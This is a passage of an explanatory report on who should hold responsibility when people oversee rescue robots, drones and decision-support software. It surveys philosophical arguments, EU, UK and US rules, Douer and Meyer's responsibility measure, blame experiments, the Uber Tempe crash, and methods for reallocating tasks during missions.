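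He compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with its own toys while a parent watches is acting alone. A child who rakes leaves at a parent's request, while the parent checks the work, is taking part in something the parent leads, even if the child does most of the raking. If an adult gets a child to rob a bank and supervises while the child holds the gun, the adult is responsible. Cars and military robots resemble the child in the last two cases, because people set their goals, supervise them and modify them when the results are unsatisfactory.

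Unpredictability alone does not remove a person's responsibility. Someone who chooses to run a dangerous device with a randomising program is still responsible for what it does, even if no one knew what that would be.

For Nyholm the hard question is which of the people involved is most responsible. In 2016 a Tesla in its autopilot mode hit a truck and killed the man in the car, and Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". That year Google accepted some responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus. Nyholm thinks that both answers can make sense, depending on whether a driver or the company is doing the supervising. He offers five questions for finding the responsible people. The warehouse gives these answers about the robot:

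1. Under whose supervision and control is it operating? The operator's.
2. Who can start it, take over or stop it? The operator.
3. Whose preferences about how to behave does it follow? Those of the maker's programmers, and of the buyer who accepted them.
4. Who is best placed to watch what it does? The operator, when no drone is in trouble.
5. Who understands, at least roughly, how it works? The maker's engineers.

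The answers favour the operator but do not all agree, and Nyholm does not say how to weigh them. He adds that ownership and job roles matter, so the rescue service and the commander are also candidates for responsibility.

Nyholm argues persuasively that a robot's independence does not leave everyone else blameless, but his argument is weaker where supervision exists only on paper. The parent in the garden is watching the child, whereas the operator is busy landing a drone with a failing battery. The conditions of Sterz and colleagues can be used to check whether the comparison holds in a particular case. Nyholm accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a machine and could neither stop nor alter it.

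### Gaps that might be worth having

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can occur and argues that some of them are good. His argument covers only tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and no option satisfies both. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them. Danaher uses a comparison from Bernard Williams to explain that the unmet duty persists, as an unsatisfied desire can. Someone who learns that their wedding was on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday, but someone who gives up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba may still want New York.

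People facing a tragic choice can pretend it is not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to another person only moves the distress, as it does for the moderators who view disturbing posts on behalf of a social network's users. A machine feels no distress, so delegating the choice to one could reduce the distress overall. That benefit is lost if everyone then looks for a human to hold responsible, so Danaher concludes that society should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open.

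Ezio Di Nucci gives the strongest reply, which is that hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget have chosen that way of dividing it, so they are as responsible as if they had done it themselves. Danaher answers that delegation puts some distance between a decision and its outcome, as when two quarrelling farmers accept an arbitrator's ruling. He adds that nobody should be blamed for a tragic choice anyway, and that a hasty search for a culprit can blame people who had no say in the outcome. He concedes that dishonest organisations could call an ordinary choice tragic to hide behind a machine. They should therefore have to show, openly and beforehand, that the choice really is tragic, and a social insurance fund could compensate anyone the machine harms.

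Declaring a bay clear is not a tragic choice in this sense, because better evidence can reveal whether anyone is under the slabs. A team does face a tragic choice if people are knocking in two bays and it has only one robot. A rescue service might then reasonably let software, or even a coin toss, choose the bay, and spare the commander any blame for the delay in reaching the other.

Danaher also suggests that it may sometimes be better for nobody to see how the software weighed the options. That conflicts with the backward link of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who want investigators to be able to trace every outcome to human decisions. In a rescue, the backward link should take priority, because if investigators can't see how the software ranked two bays, they could also overlook an ordinary fault, such as a strip missing from its map.

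### How laws name the holder

Legislators have had to settle in practice who holds the duty, and they have put it in different places.

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops a high-risk AI system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, though courts will have to decide what "effectively" means. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover causal power, epistemic access and self-control,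 but barely address the overseer's intentions. They also criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding which emergency call gets a crew first. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will start on 2 August 2028. Software that labels warm spots in rubble does not clearly belong to either group, so a rescue service would need legal advice before relying on the Act.

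EU drone law distinguishes the operator, the person or organisation that runs the drones, from the remote pilot, the person responsible for conducting a flight safely. The remote pilot either steers the drone or watches an automatic flight and remains able to change its course. The warehouse "operator" is therefore a remote pilot in the law's sense, and the rescue service is the operator. Implementing Regulation 2019/947 requires the operator to designate a remote pilot for each flight. For riskier operations in which no pilot can intervene, the operator must instead ensure that people's tasks and responsibilities are properly allocated in every phase. The EU's common aviation rules do not cover firefighting and search and rescue under a member state's control unless the state chooses to apply them, so national law may decide the matter for the warehouse.

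Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving has a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that answers for how it drives. The person who could take the wheel, the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. That person must still take over when the vehicle gives proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees it. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act covers road vehicles, but its principle that a maker answers for the behaviour it controls would also suit machines in warehouses.

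The United States is considering a similar move for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. Under Part 107, its current rules for small drones, a certified remote pilot in command is directly responsible for each flight. The proposed Part 108 has no individual pilot certificate and relies on what DroneLife calls a "corporate responsibility model". People would still have defined roles. AirData, a drone software vendor, describes an operations supervisor with final authority over the safety of all the company's flights, and flight coordinators who may each watch several aircraft at once. A coordinator with several drones could have the same trouble as the warehouse operator, but the company would have the primary duty to make sure its staff were qualified.

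The rule is not final. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) reports that the agency reopened comments until 11 February 2026, mainly on when crewed aircraft must give way to drones. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final text has been under White House review since 10 July and that the law requires it by 7 December 2026. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the transportation department's chief of staff says what is already public is "very much what's coming". Once the rule is final, American fire departments could probably still fly under their existing waivers, according to DroneLife.

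### Signing for the east bay

Under this view, the software may measure the coverage, combine the evidence and recommend an answer. A lock may hold the excavator back, but a person must release it. In the warehouse that person is the commander, who alone has the authority to call in the excavator and would have to face the inquiry.

Naming the commander is useful only if the commander meets the four conditions for effective oversight. If responsibility is matched to ability, authority and support, the commander already has the marked map, the detector's miss rate and the power to order another pass. The commander must also be alert enough to use them and free of pressure to hand over the excavator by a set time. A signed release would record the time, the map and miss rate the commander saw, and any gap the commander accepted, with the reason. An inquiry could then follow the backward link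 to the buyer who accepted the meaning of "complete" and to the company that tested the detector, each of whom answers for their own decision.

If the software proved five times as reliable as commanders, the service could adopt a rule that commanders must follow the software in stated conditions. The chief officer who approved the rule would answer for it, and each commander would answer for checking that the conditions held. If the commander has ninety seconds and no map, nobody on the site can meaningfully sign, and the excavator has to wait. Someone in the next bay may die during the delay, so the service should decide before the call-out how long a commander may wait, and record who decided.

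## Does responsibility fall on those who shape the outcome?

A commander who follows reliable software nearly every time still signs the release, but the signature rarely changes what the excavator does. A planner who assigns responsibility by role would hold the commander responsible, because declaring the bay clear is the commander's job, while one who assigns it by influence, to the people whose choices changed the result, might hold the company that built the thermal detector responsible.

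In work done by hand, these criteria usually lead to the same person, since whoever has the job also does it. Automation can make them lead to different answers, because an organisation can leave a person's title and duties unchanged while a machine takes over most of the decisions.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call the duties that come with a post "role responsibility" and the person's actual contribution to the result "causal responsibility". Sommerville uses "causal responsibility" for a kind of duty, so "influence" is a clearer word for what Douer and Meyer measure.

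### Measuring the person's share

Suppose somebody has to guess what an operator will do next. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how uncertain that guess is. It is 1 bit when two actions are equally likely and 0 when the action is certain. Now let the guesser see the machine's recommendation. If it gives the answer away, the operator adds nothing to what the machine has already settled. If the guesser is as uncertain as before, the operator is deciding alone. The model divides the uncertainty that remains by the uncertainty at the start:

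Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- Z is the action that the person and the machine together end up taking.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's readings of m measurable features of its surroundings, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). Here p(z) is the probability of a possible action z, and the sum runs over all possible actions.
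- The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did.

Many systems only sort things into two categories and leave the choice to a person. The formula then becomes simpler, with X for the person's choice, Y for the machine's classification, and H(X, Y) for the entropy of the two taken together:

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

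The result ranges from 0, when the machine's output determines what the person does, to 1, when the person's choice is independent of that output.

A later laboratory study, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), provides an example in which a factory inspector sorts items, four in ten of them defective. The inspector alone would sort 69% of items correctly, and a warning system that shows a red or green light gets 87% right. The inspector gains a point for each correct decision, loses one for rejecting a good item and loses two for accepting a defective one. An inspector who knows all this and wants the most points should follow the light unless an item looks extreme. For 1,000 items, this strategy gives the following results.

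| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 417 | 8 | 425 |
| Green light | 8 | 567 | 575 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

The entropy of the light, H(Y), and the entropy of the inspector's choices, H(X), are both 0.984 bits. The entropy of the four combinations, H(X, Y), is 1.102 bits. The inspector's share of responsibility is therefore (1.102 − 0.984) / 0.984, or 12%. The inspector makes the final decision on every item but overrules the light on only 16. If the warning system were no better than the inspector, the inspector's share would be 69%.

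The measure depends mainly on how the person's detection sensitivity, written d′, compares with the machine's. A detector's d′ is the distance between the average defective item and the average good one as the detector perceives them, in standard deviations. The inspector's d′ is 1 and the accurate system's is 2.3. Douer and Meyer calculate that a person's share falls below 20% once the machine's d′ is more than double the person's, and nears zero once it is more than triple. It makes no difference whether the operator must approve each action or may only veto it, provided there is enough time to do either.

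An operator's share of responsibility rises when the machine's designers weigh errors differently than the operator does. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share stays under 10% as long as the designers and the operator agree on how bad each kind of error is. The share reaches 40 to 50% when the machine's and the operator's decision thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, because the operator has good reason to doubt advice based on someone else's priorities.

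The measure does not reflect the quality of a person's contribution. An inspector who ignored the light and tossed a coin would score 100%, because the coin toss has no connection with the light. The calculations also assume that people and machines perform steadily over time, and they leave out time pressure, which would matter a great deal to an operator with a failing drone.

### What inspectors did and what they felt

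Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the formula predicts by having 60 students play the inspector. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, and defective items were longer on average. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped a lot for half of the students and less for the others, so one group was weak at the task and the other strong. Every student judged 100 items with a weak warning system and 100 with an accurate one, and the first 50 in each set were for learning. Afterwards the students answered three questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they had contributed. Douer and Meyer put the students' actual choices into the formula.

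| Inspector alone | Warning system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% correct | 69% correct | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% correct | 87% correct | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% correct | 69% correct | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% correct | 87% correct | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was close in most conditions but failed where the system was much better than the person. Weak inspectors overrated themselves and overruled the accurate system too often. Their combined d′ with it was 2.0, below the 2.3 they would have achieved by always obeying the light. Overruling the system increased their influence but made their results worse, which counts against treating influence as a sign of responsible conduct.

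A second experiment gave 30 weak inspectors two accurate systems. One gave errors the same weight as the inspectors did. The other was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it showed red for 99.6% of the defective items and also for 65% of the good ones. The formula predicts that the inspectors' share of responsibility is 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. A thermal detector that labels almost every warm spot a person would likewise leave most of the judgement to the operator, however good its sensor is.

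Across the six conditions of both experiments, the average predicted and measured shares correlate at 0.98, so they rise and fall together, but they differ by 34 and 31 points where the machine was far superior. The students' feelings also followed the measured shares closely, although their opinion of the system affected those feelings more than their actual contribution did.

### Milk and detergent

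*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Pressing the button then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead climb the container and look inside, which delays production and costs 750 shekels if the alert was correct.

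Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators can often remember when they last filled a container, and they estimated that their judgement is right nine times in ten. But even when the operator suspects a false alert, the container is empty more than 997 times in 1,000. On these figures, flushing a suspicious container has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking it, so the best policy is to obey every alert. The alert then completely determines the action, and the operator's share of responsibility is zero.

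Five people at the factory read descriptions of three incidents and rated the operator's responsibility for the loss from 0 to 100%. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and 2,000 litres were lost. A control-room operator rated the responsibility as low, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker put it at or near the top of the scale. In the last incident, the operator distrusted an alert, went to check and found that it was correct. Most of the five thought this was right, yet the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

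Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how managers in general think. They also say their laboratory study found the same tendency to hold others more responsible than oneself, but the version of that study described above reports that students judged another person much as they judged themselves.

The zero also depends on which options the analysts allowed the operator. The supervisor said that the operator could have called a colleague, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. But the operator had no particular reason for suspicion, so this would mean calling about every alert. Preventing one loss would then take nearly 3,900 calls a month, a saving of 1.3 shekels per call. Calling only about suspicious alerts would save around 11 shekels per call, which might be worthwhile. A cheaper option is for the control system to display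 when somebody last filled each container. This would give the operator independent evidence and therefore some influence over the outcome.

### Blame in teams of people and AI

The factory's staff were judging a colleague, whereas *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also take more responsibility on themselves when they work with a machine. In four studies with 1,801 participants, a team of two at a bank made a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants learned whether the person's teammate was an AI or a human, but the story did not indicate which of the two had caused the mistake. They rated responsibility on a 100-point scale, and the table shows the average ratings for the person.

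| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Somebody else's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | Somebody else's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, judging others | 601 in both versions | Somebody else's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4, judging oneself | | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

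In every study, the person's rating was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy, since participants saw the AI as bound by its instructions and the person as free to question or overrule it. The data did not support two other explanations, that people feel threatened by AI at work or that they think AI lacks a mind. The studies are limited, however, because all four used imagined events at a bank and none was preregistered, meaning the researchers did not publish their analysis plan in advance.

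*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, decision support greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. The correct action always remained available except on the last flight, when the experimenters made every action end in a crash so that everyone would experience one.

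Participants with a single available action felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Only the participants with a single action made better decisions than the others. They could reject that action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions (about 3%). Limiting an operator to two safe-looking choices may therefore preserve a feeling of responsibility without improving the result. It also does not guarantee the operator much influence, since a system could offer one sensible option and one absurd one.

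### Do people blame machines less, or more?

Earlier experiments have produced mixed results on whether people blame automation more or less than humans. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reviews several of them. In one, participants held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In another, participants judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than one caused by a person, and blamed the automation and its designers more. In Gall and Stanton's own experiment, 31 people guided simulated aircraft with an artificial teammate whose appearance and military rank varied. Participants accepted more of the blame for failures when the teammate looked human and ranked below them.

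Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different arrangements, since the people observers can blame differ between a car that drives alone and a car with a supervisor. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* judged the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They held the other people and companies connected with the machine more responsible when it was autonomous. Appointing a supervisor may therefore reduce the blame on everyone else, including those who built the machine.

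How independent the machine seems also matters. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame and credit than a non-autonomous one, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the result. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation.

It fits less well with the results of *Who's to Blame?* by Meier, Wylie and Laham. In three studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medicine and military decisions, people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a person or a machine. More blame for one agent meant less for the other. The broken norm is clear when a doctor ignores a protocol, but the loan studies deliberately gave no sign of who had erred. People may judge by the evidence when they have it and otherwise by the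 person's role. No experiment described here tested this directly, but if it is right, a team that keeps poor records also exposes its operators to more blame.

People can still be blamed for an outcome they were poorly placed to prevent. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about a crash involving a partly automated car and rated how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were. They blamed the driver most, although they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for her to avoid. TU Delft's account of the research, *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, calls constant vigilance an unreasonable demand and points out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long.

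### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure despite having limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed that a valve had closed because a light on the panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The commander who hears "search complete" is in much the same position.

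Douer and Meyer connect this idea with their own. Designers often keep a person in a system to handle unexpected events, even though the person may be unable to handle them. Someone who contributes almost nothing to the outcome can then bear the moral and legal responsibility for it.

It can be hard to decide whether a case fits this criterion, as a death in Tempe, Arizona, shows. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. She did not have to drive, but she had to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

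The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. By the time it recognised that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one, and Uber's design relied on the operator, not the software, to brake hard and soften the impact. Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Vasquez had been looking at her phone during the trip, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

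The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Only Vasquez was prosecuted. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the question of Uber's liability, wrote that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

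Vasquez was not a pure example of Elish's idea, because she had a real chance to prevent the death and missed it through her own conduct. The distribution of the consequences does resemble a crumple zone, however. The company chose how the software would brake and how many people would sit in the car, and it knew that the job was monotonous, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

### A duty for the rare moment

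People who assign responsibility by role can reply that influence is the wrong test. A lifeguard on a calm beach may go a whole summer without a rescue, but still has a duty to watch the water and deserves blame for sleeping through a drowning. Nyholm's comparison of a robot to a child working under a parent's supervision supports this conclusion.

The lifeguard example works because an average doesn't show when the influence occurs. Douer and Meyer's measure averages over every decision, which suits a designer planning for many future cases. They also describe a measure for a single past event. An agent scores 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action made a difference to the outcome. If the warehouse operator had reported the missed strip and the commander would have listened, N is 0 and the operator scores 1. If the commander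 would have sent in the excavator regardless, one other thing has to change, so the operator scores 1/2. Over a year of searches, the same operator might have an average share of 5%. The Tempe operator's average share was probably tiny too, but their share in the last few seconds was large.

A defender of the role criterion therefore has to show that whoever holds the role can influence the outcome in the cases the duty covers. A lifeguard has that influence because they can see a swimmer in trouble and reach them. The dairy operator could not tell false alerts from true ones well enough to act on the difference, so a duty to prevent flushing mistakes gives that operator nothing useful to do. Calling the duty part of the job does not meet the conditions for effective oversight, and it leaves an authority-responsibility mismatch that no amount of monitoring would fix.

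Defenders of the influence criterion would have to show that the person's share stays low even when the machine is wrong, not just on average, and that nobody would be worse off if the person stopped watching. Perversely, the criterion could also let a maker reduce an operator's responsibility by making the machine's advice harder to question, and let an operator gain responsibility by overruling good advice, as the weak inspectors did. Douer and Meyer do not ask for operators to interfere more. They argue that once machines clearly outperform people, society must choose between letting the machines work alone and limiting their use, because a person kept in the system only to satisfy a rule has no real effect.

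That choice is too stark for the warehouse case. The thermal software may be much better than the operator at recognising a body and still have no information about parts of the floor the drone never flew over. The commander, the operator and the detector's maker each influence a different way the declaration could go wrong, so each can hold a duty for that part. A person's role determines which duty they hold, and whether they can fairly hold it depends on their influence over the failure it covers.

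A rescue service could apply that test in an exercise by hiding dummies in strips of floor that the robot skips. If operators find nine out of ten dummies, they can carry out the duty. If they find only one, assigning it to them mainly protects whoever wrote the plan, and the service needs to give them better information or move the duty to someone who has it.

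## Should the assignment change during a mission?

The warehouse operator was running three machines when one drone's battery failed, and from then on nobody was watching the robot. A second operator could have taken over the robot, or software could have landed the drone. Changing the assignment during a mission allows a team to respond to workload, breakdowns and new events, but the commander may call the wrong person. With a fixed assignment, everyone knows throughout the search who is watching what.

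*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Philippe Rauffet's 2021 thesis, distinguishes static allocation, which designers fix in advance, from dynamic allocation, which can change during a mission. A static allocation cannot adapt to situations the designers did not foresee. For a dynamic one, they have to settle "who does what under what conditions" and who holds authority and responsibility after each change. Some systems would need dynamic allocation. For example, if airlines ever fly with a single pilot, someone on the ground may have to land the aircraft through its automation when that pilot falls ill.

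### When changing makes sense

Rauffet takes four conditions from work by Debernard in 1993. If any of them fails, designers should keep the allocation static.

- The system has several tasks to do at once.
- The demands vary, with periods of too little work and periods of too much.
- Machines can do tasks that the operator usually does.
- The operator is present in the system.

The warehouse search easily meets every condition except the third. Software may be able to land a drone, but it may not be able to tell whether a half-buried shape is a person, so planners have to check that condition separately for each function. The condition matters less if another person can take the task.

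*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, gives another reason to change roles, one that concerns the worker more than the mission. Changing roles balances the load between a person and a robot, and varying who does which task spares the person from overload and repetitive work. The review covers methods that assign roles by the person's physical or cognitive load, the complexity of the task, or a mix of these. It counts responsibility as part of a role, but none of these criteria determines who should hold it.

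### What sets off a change

Rauffet also lists three triggers for reallocating work, which Kaber and Endsley described in 2004:

- A critical event, such as a breakdown. In the warehouse, a battery warning could hand the drone to landing software.
- Falling performance. If the operator leaves too many warm spots unjudged, a second operator starts taking some of them.
- The operator's physiological state. Sensors pick up signs of strain, such as a faster heartbeat or wider pupils, and the software takes over part of the work.

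Events are the easiest trigger to build and to explain, but designers have to list them beforehand and might miss some, such as a fallen rack. A trigger based on performance covers more cases but can come too late, because experienced operators find ways to keep up their results under strain, and their performance declines only slightly before it collapses.

Physiological signs might give an earlier warning, but they are hard to measure and interpret. In a flight simulator, Rauffet and his colleagues recorded fighter pilots' heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance. The skin readings were too noisy to use, probably because the pilots moved, and a rescue worker in a collapsed building moves more. The pilots' pupils were narrower during landing, which the researchers interpreted as possible fatigue. A program that treats narrow pupils as a sign of spare capacity would give a tired operator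 more work.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described similar triggers, along with computer models of the pilot's performance, in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. They admitted that their design advice rested mostly on "armchair" analysis because there was little evidence. They also reported the usual view that the pilot should consent to each change in automation, except when failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences. But asking for consent adds to the pilot's workload, often when the pilot is already busy.

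### Two tests of reallocation

Rauffet's group tested software that adjusted its help to the operator's mental workload, which it estimated in real time. The 24 participants operated a simulated swarm of drones, searching for vehicles, answering messages and managing search zones. At high workload, the software made unread messages and empty zones flash. At overload, it also marked reported targets on the map, sent drones to empty zones and inspected vehicles by itself.

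With help, participants handled messages better, detected a larger share of the vehicles and followed procedures more closely than in an earlier run of the same scenario without it. They also spent less time at high workload. However, they did not neutralise more vehicles, and their time in overload did not fall significantly, although the strongest help was meant for that state. Rauffet points out that participants who found more vehicles also gave themselves more to do. The study compared help with no help, so it cannot show that changing the allocation caused the improvements. The same aids might have worked as well if they had been on all the time.

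Work can also move between people. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a program that assigns each robot failure to an operator. Compared with random assignment, the program raised the team's success rate from 69% to 85% and cut the average duration of a failure from 313 seconds to 258. It also shared the work more evenly, as the time the two operators spent on recovery differed by 34 seconds instead of 132. Random assignment is a weak baseline, because a rescue service would at least give each operator particular robots.

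### The ladder of trust

Baber and colleagues propose reallocating functions according to how much team members trust one another. Each member keeps a trust score for every teammate and updates it as new information comes in. The score reflects a teammate's capability, predictability (how likely the teammate is to succeed) and integrity, which covers legal and ethical limits as well as the team's values.

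The scores move up and down, hence the "ladder". If the best-qualified agent for a function has a low rating among its teammates, the function could go to the next most suitable agent, provided that agent would also stay within the limits. Baber and colleagues suggest treating the resulting allocation as a contract between the agent that performs a function and those its performance affects.

Baber and colleagues explored the idea in a computer maze. The team's goal is to get all four agents out by the shortest route, but an agent may prefer to collect tokens or pass through gates. They converted the colour ratings used in coactive design into numbers from 0 to 3 and scored each agent as a performer.

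| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The same agents total 2, 3, 2 and 5 as supporters. An agent with a low total is probably less flexible, but totals are a poor guide to choosing an agent for a particular job. The collector and the neutral agent both score 9 as performers, yet the neutral agent is a much better choice for helping a trapped teammate.

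The simulation did not test whether the ladder improves a team's work. No people took part, and Baber and colleagues set the scores from assumptions about each agent. They report that the combined trust measure rose and fell during the runs, as they had expected, but they give no figures. They also do not compare a team that reallocates functions by trust with one that keeps its original assignment.

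In the warehouse, the ladder would also depend on somebody noticing the failure. The robot's score would stay high after it missed the strip, because everyone believed its message. If the operator found the gap, the score would fall, but no other machine in the team can crawl under the racks. The low score would then be more useful as a reason to check the robot's track than to replace the robot.

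### Switching by cost

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) covers a narrower case, in which one person and one automatic controller take turns flying a drone. Its model, Flip-Team, chooses switches to minimize a total penalty that includes poor flying and the effort and risk of switching.

When the controller is flying, the choice depends on four quantities:

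- D is the expected extra cost, from now on, of leaving the controller in charge instead of the person.
- h is the cost to the person of taking over, such as the attention it demands.
- a is the cost to the controller of requesting a takeover.
- p is the probability that the person steps in without being asked.

| Option | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the controller flying | D |
| Rely on the person to step in unasked | h + (1 − p)D |
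| The controller asks and the person takes over | h + a |

The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. Relying on the person, who steps in with probability p, is better than leaving the controller in charge if pD is greater than h, and better than an arranged handover if (1 − p)D is less than a. Both can be true only if p is at least h / (h + a), which is 0.6 for the values in the paper's test (h = 0.3 and a = 0.2). If p is lower than that, the team should not rely on the person to step in, and the controller has to ask for a handover.

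Banik and Hovakimyan's published formula for the best switch does not always minimize these costs. With p = 0.3 and D = 0.4, it gives an arranged handover at a cost of 0.5, although leaving the controller in charge would cost 0.4.

They tested the model on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a set height. The table gives averages over 1,000 descents, and a lower cost is better.

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under the person's control |
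|---|---|---|---|
| Controller always flies | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person always flies | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Person flies whenever the error is above a limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than when the person always flew and 11% lower than when the controller always flew. (The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, but these do not match its results.) Switching on error alone, a simple version of the performance trigger, was worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but that strategy switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so the timing of its switches probably mattered more than their number.

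The "person" in this test was a second control program, and the researchers manually set the probability that it would step in. Flip-Team changed control almost twice, on average, during each three-second descent. Rauffet considers about ten seconds an acceptable time for a driver to take back control of a partly automated car. The result supports the idea of weighing the disadvantages of a switch, but it does not show that people could switch control that often.

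The most useful part for a rescue service is the threshold for p, the probability that the operator steps in, below which the robot should stop and ask. For example, p is low when an operator is landing a drone with a failing battery, because they are unlikely to notice the robot's detour. Banik and Hovakimyan also suggest estimating p during use by counting how often the person steps in when they could.

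### What changes cost the rest of the team

Flip-Team accounts for the burden a switch places on the two agents who swap control, but not on a commander who has to know whom to call. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that when a system reallocates work by itself, the result may not suit its users, and that this harms transparency, predictability and coordination. *What to Automate* (2013) adds that changing the level of automation can temporarily lower the operator's performance. A workload trigger makes that change when the operator has little spare capacity.

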